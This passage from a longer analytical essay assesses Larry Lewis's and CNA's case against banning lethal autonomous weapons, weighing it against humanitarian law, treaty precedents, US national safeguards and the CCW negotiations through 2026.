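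Lewis's second answer is to Sparrow's demand that machines be perfect. Sparrow's reason is that we can expect human soldiers not to target civilians. Lewis objects that soldiers in Afghanistan, Iraq, Syria and Yemen have not met this expectation. But Sparrow may be saying what we demand of soldiers rather than predicting what they will do. If so, their honest mistakes don't show that the demand is wrong. Perfection is still an odd requirement, since hardly any weapon now in use would meet it.

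Lewis prefers a test from the philosophers Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller, under which an autonomous weapon should pose no more risk to civilians than a human soldier would. The test allows some risk, as society does when it accepts medicines that have side effects. Society also accepts that a bridge may collapse in conditions beyond those its engineers allowed for, and blames nobody when that happens. Armies gain from autonomous weapons because the weapons cost less and keep soldiers out of danger, but Simpson and Müller think it would be wrong to achieve those gains by putting local civilians at greater risk.

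This is a more reasonable standard than perfection, although the bridge is hard to reconcile with Lewis's claim that there is no responsibility gap. In work introduced by the Asser Institute's *Rhetoric and regulation*, Klaudia Klonowska and Taylor Kate Woodcock question whether comparing humans with AI helps much in deciding if an attack is lawful. A weapon's good average record would not excuse a particular attack that broke the law.

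HCSS (2025), a think tank in The Hague, warns that terms such as "unintended engagements" may not match the standards of IHL. Lewis's preferred measure has this problem because it would leave out illegal attacks that are not inadvertent, such as one that knowingly kills far too many civilians for a small military gain.

### Slaughterbots

Russell made the film *Slaughterbots* with funding from the Future of Life Institute and showed it at the CCW in November 2017. In the film, an arms manufacturer demonstrates tiny quadcopters that pick out and kill chosen people, and unknown attackers then use them against targets that include the US Congress and university students. Lewis describes the attackers as a repressive regime killing its own civilians. He argues that IHL does not govern that situation, so a new IHL treaty would be irrelevant. He adds that IHL would already forbid the same attack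 in a war because the victims are civilians, so a new treaty would be redundant.

The first half of this dilemma is a fair point about the CCW, which deals with armed conflict, but a new treaty could reach further. Human Rights Watch wants a treaty that covers policing as well as war. Bonnie Docherty, lead author on the group's 2025 report, predicts in *Urgent Need for Treaty on Autonomous Weapon Systems*, from Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, that the weapons will spread to law enforcement and border control. A ban on production would also make them harder for a repressive regime to buy, whichever law governed their use.

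In the second half of his argument, Lewis treats a treaty as a rule about whom one may attack, but campaigners mostly want a rule about which weapons may exist. His charge still fits some of the text diplomats have drafted since. Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) complains that the first five paragraphs of the draft prohibitions largely repeat existing IHL, and asks for a specific ban on systems that target people.

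Russell worries mainly about scale, and he thinks both sides have paid too much attention to accuracy. An AI-powered quadcopter could be smaller than a tin of shoe polish and kill with three grams of explosive. A shipping container could hold a million of them, and one person could launch them all because none needs a human supervisor. A swarm might kill every male aged 12 to 60 in a city, or every member of an ethnic group. Lewis counts on better target recognition to protect civilians, but it would also make such a weapon more useful to a murderer.

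Russell calls this scenario speculative. His nearest real example is the Kargu-2, a Turkish drone the size of a dinner plate. He cites a 2021 UN report that Kargu drones had hunted down retreating fighters in Libya, though Human Rights Watch says only that forces there "reportedly" used it as an autonomous weapon. The Libyan case involved far fewer drones than the million in a container that Russell's scenario describes. But Lewis's dilemma applies equally to one drone or a million, so he can't use it to answer an argument that depends on the number of weapons.

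In late 2019 Russell met with supporters and opponents of autonomous weapons to look for a compromise. They considered a treaty that would set a minimum weight and explosive charge for such weapons, which would rule out small anti-personnel weapons but allow autonomous submarines and tanks. Russell has misgivings because the treaty would in effect accept that machines may decide whom to kill. Lewis's paper gives very little reason to oppose such a treaty.

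### Signature strikes

The film also led Lewis to worry about the use of AI in "signature strikes". In such strikes in Pakistan, US drones attacked people because the available signs suggested they were a militant group, without the US knowing who they were. The strikes killed noncombatants, including several hostages. Lewis feared that machine learning would make targeting even more opaque, since it draws on larger data sets and usually can't show how it reached a result. He wrote that using it to choose targets without independent verification might violate IHL, and he urged governments to exclude AI from signature strikes.

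This brings him closer to the campaigners than he seems to realize. According to Human Rights Watch, autonomous weapons would identify people by "target profiles", which are proxies such as weight, heat or sound. The ICRC's *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons* warns that users will probably not know who or what their weapon will hit. A weapon that attacks anyone who fits a profile is carrying out something very like a signature strike, with no time for independent verification. If governments applied Lewis's exclusion consistently, they would have to give up many of the autonomous weapons that target people, though not those that shoot down missiles.

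### Lawful attacks that still kill civilians

Lewis never thought that obeying IHL was enough. In his March 2018 paper for CNA, he explained why using the example of self-driving cars that crashed five times as often as ordinary ones without ever being at fault. He also cited a self-driving bus that had an accident on its first day on the road, in November 2017. A taxi stopped in front of the bus, the bus stopped too, and the taxi reversed into it.

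Soldiers can be similarly blameless. If they honestly and reasonably mistake a girl with a sickle for a fighter, their attack may be lawful even though it kills her. Lewis designed his safety net to catch such mistakes.

The war in Gaza supports Lewis's view of the limits of legal review. Perry World House's *Designing Lawful Military AI* notes that Lavender and Gospel, two Israeli systems that generate targets, could in principle pass the review that the law requires for new weapons. The problem is how armies use them, at high speed and volume.

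If existing law is not enough, it is hard to see why more law would be redundant. Lewis would supplement existing law with policy. He argues that law defines what a military can do, while policy determines what it will do. But a government can drop a policy whenever it likes, and a treaty is harder to abandon.

### Could the law require autonomous weapons?

Lewis's boldest legal claim is that IHL might one day oblige armies to use LAWS. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, which the United States has not ratified, requires "all feasible precautions in the choice of means and methods of attack" to avoid or at least minimise harm to civilians. If an army has an autonomous weapon that endangers civilians less than soldiers would in the same setting, choosing the weapon would be a feasible precaution, and sending soldiers instead might break the law. Lewis says only that one "could" argue this,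 and that it would take good data on the relative risks.

The reasoning is sound but incomplete, and nobody had the data it depends on. ICRAC told the GGE in 2018 that there was "absolutely no evidence" that the technology could comply with IHL, let alone do better than soldiers. Article 57 also applies to every means the attacker has. If a soldier with AI warnings were safer for civilians than a soldier or a machine alone, the article would support using the combination, which a ban on LAWS would permit.

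Article 57 also cannot oblige a state to use a weapon it has renounced in another treaty, so the argument gives governments no legal reason to refuse a ban. It does show that a ban could do harm, because if the machines turned out to be safer, some civilians would be less well protected without them.

### Whether the law needs changing

Dear and Pacholska defend Lewis's distinction between narrow and general AI in *The Misguided Effort to Regulate Military AI*, a 2026 article in the journal of the British defence institute RUSI. They argue that existing law is technology-neutral and sufficient for narrow AI. In their view, people remain responsible when they delegate lethal force to machines, so there is no need for new law or for international discussions of LAWS. Instead, they want the UN to discuss artificial general intelligence and the law on when states may go to war. They go further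 than Lewis, who wanted the Geneva talks to continue with a different agenda.

Human Rights Watch's newest legal analysis, from June 2026, covers AI that helps people choose targets, not autonomous weapons. It relies on existing law more than one might expect from an organisation that campaigns for a treaty. Attackers must be able to foresee a weapon's effects well enough to limit them. If testers can't establish how an AI system will behave, Human Rights Watch argues, using it in an attack is illegal even if no civilian is harmed. An army that uses AI to speed up its attacks cannot claim it had no time for precautions, because it created the time pressure itself. The organisation wants a moratorium on basing targeting decisions on AI until states adopt safeguards.

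Both sides accept that existing law covers military AI, but they disagree about whether armies can obey it when using systems that nobody can fully test. Human Rights Watch has the stronger argument because its reasoning applies to both narrow and general AI, while Dear and Pacholska's reassurance applies only to narrow AI. But if the law already forbids unpredictable systems, a treaty against them would mainly make the ban clearer and harder to evade.

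Human Rights Watch has also changed its position. In 2016 it said only an absolute ban could address all the dangers. By 2025 it wanted to prohibit weapons that operate without meaningful human control or that target people, and to regulate the rest. Its *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a statement from September, supports draft rules that would restrict the types of target, the area and the duration of an attack, and require a way to deactivate the weapon. These rules are close to the limits Lewis recommended in 2018 on where such weapons are used. They would let a military keep a system that shoots down missiles at sea, but Human Rights Watch would still want to ban one that searches a town for people to kill.

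## Treaty precedents, national safeguards and the talks since 2018

Lewis's research centre also looked to past arms control agreements for evidence of what a ban would achieve. CNA's *Arms Control and Lethal Autonomy*, a short summary from around 2018, compares six that banned or limited particular weapons. CNA lists no author for it, only Lewis and Andrew Ilachinski as contacts, so its conclusions are CNA's and may not all be Lewis's, although they fit his views closely.

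### Six agreements

North Korea had signed none of the six agreements, and Iran and Syria had each signed only one. CNA concludes that such states might well stay out of a treaty on LAWS too, and that American forces should prepare to face these weapons with or without a treaty. This is sensible military planning but a weak argument against a treaty. Few people would scrap the ban on chemical weapons, one of the six agreements, just because North Korea never joined.

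The number of signatories is also a poor measure of compliance. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, and international investigators later found that its air force had dropped sarin in 2017.

More surprisingly, CNA found that the United States, Russia and China tend to make the same choice. All three signed five of the agreements and refused the Convention on Cluster Munitions of 2008. One of the five covers landmines, though CNA doesn't specify which treaty it counted. It must have been the CCW's protocol on mines, which restricts them without banning them, because none of the three joined the Mine Ban Treaty of 1997.

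The three powers also chose alike on the 1997 treaty, which CNA did not count. Including it makes a second pattern easier to see, which is that the great powers joined the agreements they could have vetoed but not the others. The CCW protocols on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers were negotiated by consensus, as was the Chemical Weapons Convention, so each power could have blocked any text it disliked. The treaties of 1997 and 2008 came from groups of willing states that had given up on consensus and negotiated elsewhere. If this pattern holds for LAWS, campaigners will have to choose between a weak treaty that includes the great powers and a strong one that doesn't.

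Six agreements are a small sample. The Alva Myrdal Centre (2026), a disarmament research centre at Uppsala University, analysed 128 arms control treaties from 1817 to 2021 and found that 40 percent of the weapons they regulate have no oversight. Some treaties give independent inspectors access, while others rely on states to report on themselves or only let states raise concerns with one another.

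Oversight would be especially difficult for LAWS. CNA points out that lethal autonomy is "a software action that leaves no trace" unless the weapon records it. An inspector could examine a drone without learning whether a pilot or the drone had chosen its last target. This difficulty is a better reason to doubt a ban than North Korea's absence. The objection is weaker for a treaty based on physical features, such as the minimum weight that Stuart Russell and others considered in 2019, because an inspector can weigh a drone.

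### The cluster munitions lesson

CNA thinks the Convention on Cluster Munitions is especially relevant to LAWS. By its account, the United States failed to make a persuasive humanitarian case for banning only indiscriminate cluster bombs, and other states adopted a broad ban that also outlawed newer munitions designed to spare civilians. The United States refused to sign, which harmed its reputation, and the world lost a chance to make war less deadly for civilians. CNA wants American diplomats to get involved early to prevent the same outcome with LAWS.

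The convention is slightly narrower than CNA suggests. It exempts munitions that contain fewer than ten submunitions, provided each weighs more than four kilograms, seeks a single target, and can destroy and deactivate itself electronically. The self-deactivating munition that Lewis praised in the *Bulletin* works in much the same way. CNA gives no casualty figures for the munitions it thinks the convention wrongly outlawed. The United States had stayed away from the conferences that produced the convention, so it was poorly placed to persuade the participants.

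Campaigners respond that a ban changes the behaviour even of states that never join. CNA's own account supports them. After refusing to sign the Convention on Cluster Munitions, the US government said it shared the treaty's humanitarian goals and adopted a policy restricting the cluster munitions it could buy and use. It seems unlikely that the US would have done this in 2008 without a hundred other governments agreeing to a ban.

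CNA recommends the same approach if other states adopt a LAWS treaty that the United States is unwilling to sign. But the 2008 policy, which was supposed to take the place of the cluster munitions treaty, is a discouraging model because it didn't last. After 2018, it would have barred the US military from using cluster munitions that left more than one percent of their submunitions unexploded. The Pentagon dropped that deadline in November 2017, and in 2023 the United States sent older cluster munitions to Ukraine. The treaty had still influenced a non-member for about a decade.

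States can also leave treaties when they feel threatened. Lithuania left the Convention on Cluster Munitions in March 2025, and later that year Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice that they were leaving the Mine Ban Treaty. They feared Russia, which belongs to neither treaty and has used both kinds of weapon heavily in Ukraine. CNA was right to worry about holdouts, at least for states that border one. Fear of invasion outweighed the stigma that campaigners rely on, and a frightened government would probably want autonomous drones at least as much as mines.

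Still, most members of both treaties stayed. Those that left the Mine Ban Treaty had to give six months' notice and defend their decision in public, while the Pentagon needed only a memorandum to abandon its deadline. Although the withdrawals show that a treaty is a weaker safeguard than campaigners hope, they are not evidence that a national policy is stronger.

Campaigners prefer a different precedent, the 1995 ban on lasers designed to blind people. The CCW states adopted it before any army had made regular use of these weapons, and the United States, Russia and China all eventually joined. Human Rights Watch's *Precedent for Preemption*, a memorandum to CCW delegates, presents the ban as a model for one on autonomous weapons. It shows that the CCW can ban a weapon in advance. But armies gave up very little, since they kept the lasers they used for aiming and measuring distances. By contrast,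 CNA describes lethal autonomy as central to American defence strategy and "hotly pursued by potential adversaries".

The memorandum also assumed that fully autonomous weapons did not exist yet. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, describes an attack near Bakhmut, Ukraine, two years earlier, in which a swarm of ten drones killed at least two soldiers. The drones' maker said that AI identified the targets. States can still ban such weapons, but it is getting late to do so preemptively.

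### The safeguards that would replace a ban

Lewis would rely on a safety net of legal reviews, national policies, better testing and gradual introduction, and CNA would add a recorder in the weapon. Most of these measures now exist somewhere, at least on paper. More than 50 governments have endorsed a political declaration, launched by the United States in 2023, in which they promise legal reviews, testing, training and the ability to switch off a system that doesn't behave as intended. The declaration isn't binding, nobody checks compliance, and neither Russia nor China has endorsed it.

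**Legal reviews** are the oldest of these safeguards. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires its members to check whether a new weapon would be illegal. The United States never ratified the protocol but reviews its weapons under its own rules. Each state judges its own weapons, usually in secret, so outsiders can't easily tell how strict the reviews are. Lewis treats these reviews as a minimum and wants national policies as well.

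The United States has done most through national policy. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, revised in 2023, still requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. That phrase has never had a clear definition, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

Even while defending policy as an alternative to a ban, Lewis criticized the Pentagon's record. In December 2019 he wrote in *War on the Rocks*, a magazine on military affairs, that the Pentagon had "done little to act on promises" about AI. According to CNA's summary of the article, he meant promises to deal with safety risks peculiar to AI and to use AI to make conflict safer. A year earlier he had told PBS that the US military had raised the maximum number of civilian deaths it would accept in a strike. It did so in late 2016, without any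 change in the law. Lewis's own examples are good evidence against relying on policy alone.

CNA cites armed drones as a success story. When some campaigners wanted international restrictions on drones, the United States introduced strict standards for identifying targets and avoiding civilians. Reported civilian casualties and criticism both fell, and interest in restrictions declined. CNA recommends a similar approach for autonomous weapons, partly because it would preserve the military's freedom of action. This is unlikely to reassure campaigners, who already suspect that best practices are a way to avoid new law. The drone standards also proved easy to weaken. In March 2019 President Trump revoked a requirement that the government publish a yearly count of the civilians it had killed in strikes outside war zones.

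The Pentagon's most ambitious attempt at the kind of reform Lewis wants began in August 2022 with an action plan to reduce civilian harm. The plan created a centre for civilian protection and put specialists on commanders' staffs, so that planners would consider civilians long before anyone fired. The programme took years of effort by Lewis and others, but in March 2025, weeks after a new president took office, American newspapers reported that the Pentagon's new leadership intended to close the main offices involved.

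Congress could make such safeguards harder to drop. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would turn the directive's review process into law. According to the Arms Control Association, the draft would require that operators be able to supervise and stop autonomous systems. It would also create a repository of failures and near misses. Records of near misses would fill a gap in the combat records Lewis studied, which mostly leave out deaths that a human prevented.

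The committee still largely endorsed the Pentagon's embrace of lethal autonomous weapons and urged it to "maximize uses" of the technology. *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (Wilbanks and Chappell, 2026) argues that important gaps remain in Congress's proposals for protecting civilians.

In line with Lewis's call for new testing methods, the Senate draft would have the Pentagon's operational testing office check autonomous systems in realistic conditions against enemies who adapt. But the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. Money and attention are going into fielding the weapons instead. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed a new command for autonomous warfare in October, and that by December its planners had a schedule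 for setting it up.

Lewis's most clearly reasoned proposal is to introduce autonomy gradually. CNA's *Incorporating Autonomy into Warfighting* recommends using it first under water and in defending ships against missiles and torpedoes, partly because navies already have some experience in these areas. The Phalanx gun, for example, can shoot down incoming missiles automatically while an operator supervises.

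CNA also says armies would need autonomy most against swarms too large and fast for people to handle, and in places where jamming cuts the link between a weapon and its operator. It acknowledges that the danger is also greatest in these situations, because nobody can step in if something goes wrong. CNA therefore proposes developing measures against unintended behaviour before using any such system.

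The war in Ukraine has not followed this sequence. The Bakhmut swarm attacked on land, and its maker said of the area selected for an attack, "we just launch it and we know everything will be dead". Castellanos-Jankiewicz adds that autonomous weapons killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026. An army fighting for survival will use a new weapon where it needs one, which is seldom where it is easiest to use safely. A government can follow CNA's schedule in peacetime but would need unusual discipline to keep to it in a war.

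Recorders would be useful to both sides of the debate. CNA wants every weapon capable of lethal autonomy to record whether a human or the machine decided to attack. The Senate draft would similarly require systems to record the data and logic behind their choice of targets. Without such records, nobody can compare the error rates of machines and soldiers, as Lewis wants to do, or enforce a treaty on human control.

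Many autonomous drones destroy themselves when they hit a target, so the drone would have to transmit its recorder's data before impact, and jamming could prevent that. The army that used the weapon would also hold the records and might not want to share them after a mistake, but a treaty could oblige it to. A ban and a recorder therefore complement each other, although CNA presents the recorder mainly as a step the United States should take by itself.

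### The talks from 2019 to 2026

Lewis's view of human control gained some acceptance in Geneva. In 2019 the CCW states adopted eleven guiding principles, one of which accepts that people may exercise control in various forms and at various stages of a weapon's life. The principles have no legal force. Around 2020, Sauer wrote in *Stepping back from the brink* that the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots tended to regard such principles as redundant. Sauer counted about thirty countries that then wanted to start negotiating a binding instrument immediately.

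Support for limits on the weapons grew quickly in the UN General Assembly in New York, where no single state has a veto. In 2022 the United States was one of 70 countries that favoured limits in the Assembly's disarmament committee, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Could Intensify Wars; US Backs Limits*. The Assembly then passed resolutions calling for action, by 152 votes to 4 in 2023 and 166 to 3 in 2024. By Lewis's reasoning, such near-unanimous votes might count as evidence of public conscience. But the resolutions only arranged for reports and further talks, and in 2025 the United States joined Russia in voting against the next one.

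In 2023, the GGE in Geneva received a mandate to formulate "elements of an instrument". The mandate left open whether the instrument would be binding. The draft text that followed would prohibit some systems and restrict how armies use others. CNAS (2022), a Washington think tank, distinguishes agreements that ban a weapon from those that regulate its use in war, and the draft combines the two.

Campaigners had also moved from a total ban to a mixture of the two. Human Rights Watch wants a treaty to require meaningful human control, which it divides into three components: how people make decisions, how the technology works, and where and for how long it operates. *New Weapons, Proven Precedent*, by Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic and Human Rights Watch, argues that drafters can take most of what they need from existing law and non-binding principles on AI.

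CNA regretted that the broad ban on cluster munitions also covered weapons that might have spared civilians. A treaty that banned some autonomous weapons and regulated the rest could avoid that mistake, depending on where states drew the line. This makes the cluster munitions example less useful to opponents of a treaty.

The CCW held its review conference in Geneva in November 2026. Løvold (2026), who wants a treaty, gives a detailed account of the week in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. Russia blocked the agenda on Monday. A clear majority then backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, and a dozen states wanted to finish in one year. By Thursday evening, opponents had proposed replacing "negotiate" with "consider and formulate", wording that would have largely repeated the 2023 mandate.

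On Friday a new draft mentioned a "framework protocol", which nobody seemed able to explain. At about 2 a.m. on Saturday the text still contained "negotiate" and a reference to prohibitions and restrictions, though the promise of a treaty was gone. Russia reportedly objected to both. By 3:30 "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions had disappeared.

The GGE now has 2027 and 2028 to draft an instrument by consensus. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that states will decide whether to make it binding only after drafting it. The United States had argued for voluntary norms, and Russia maintained that existing law was enough. The campaigners, now called Stop Killer Robots, counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. Support has grown, though that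 figure isn't directly comparable with Sauer's thirty, which covered only states demanding immediate negotiations.

Switzerland, which presided over the conference, called the result a "significant step forward", while the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate. The Swiss view has a little merit, because the GGE may now draft a whole instrument instead of a list of elements. Løvold's conclusion that serious states will have to go elsewhere is more persuasive, because the United States and Russia can block the instrument in 2028 as easily as they blocked the mandate.

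The outcome also counts against Lewis's view that the talks had stalled because nobody had clearly defined the problem. By 2026 delegates had spent three years drafting specific rules, and in the end they split over whether to negotiate at all.

If treaty supporters leave the CCW, as supporters of the mine and cluster munitions treaties did, they will probably do so without the United States, Russia and China. CNA had advised American diplomats to influence the talks so that the country would not be marginalised, and to preserve the military's freedom of action. In November 2026 the diplomats gave priority to freedom of action.

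### Lewis since 2020

Lewis's clearest statements on regulation still appear to be those from 2018 to 2020. Lawfare's contributor page, *Larry Lewis*, describes him as leading CNA's programme on civilian harm mitigation and having founded its AI centre. His 2022 report with Ilachinski covers how armies can use AI to protect civilians.

It is unclear from Lewis's earlier statements whether he would oppose the current proposals. He called it a mistake to ban LAWS "entirely", and few governments in Geneva are now asking for that. He might still object to a ban on all autonomous weapons that target people, since he believed machines could one day tell civilians from fighters better than soldiers do.
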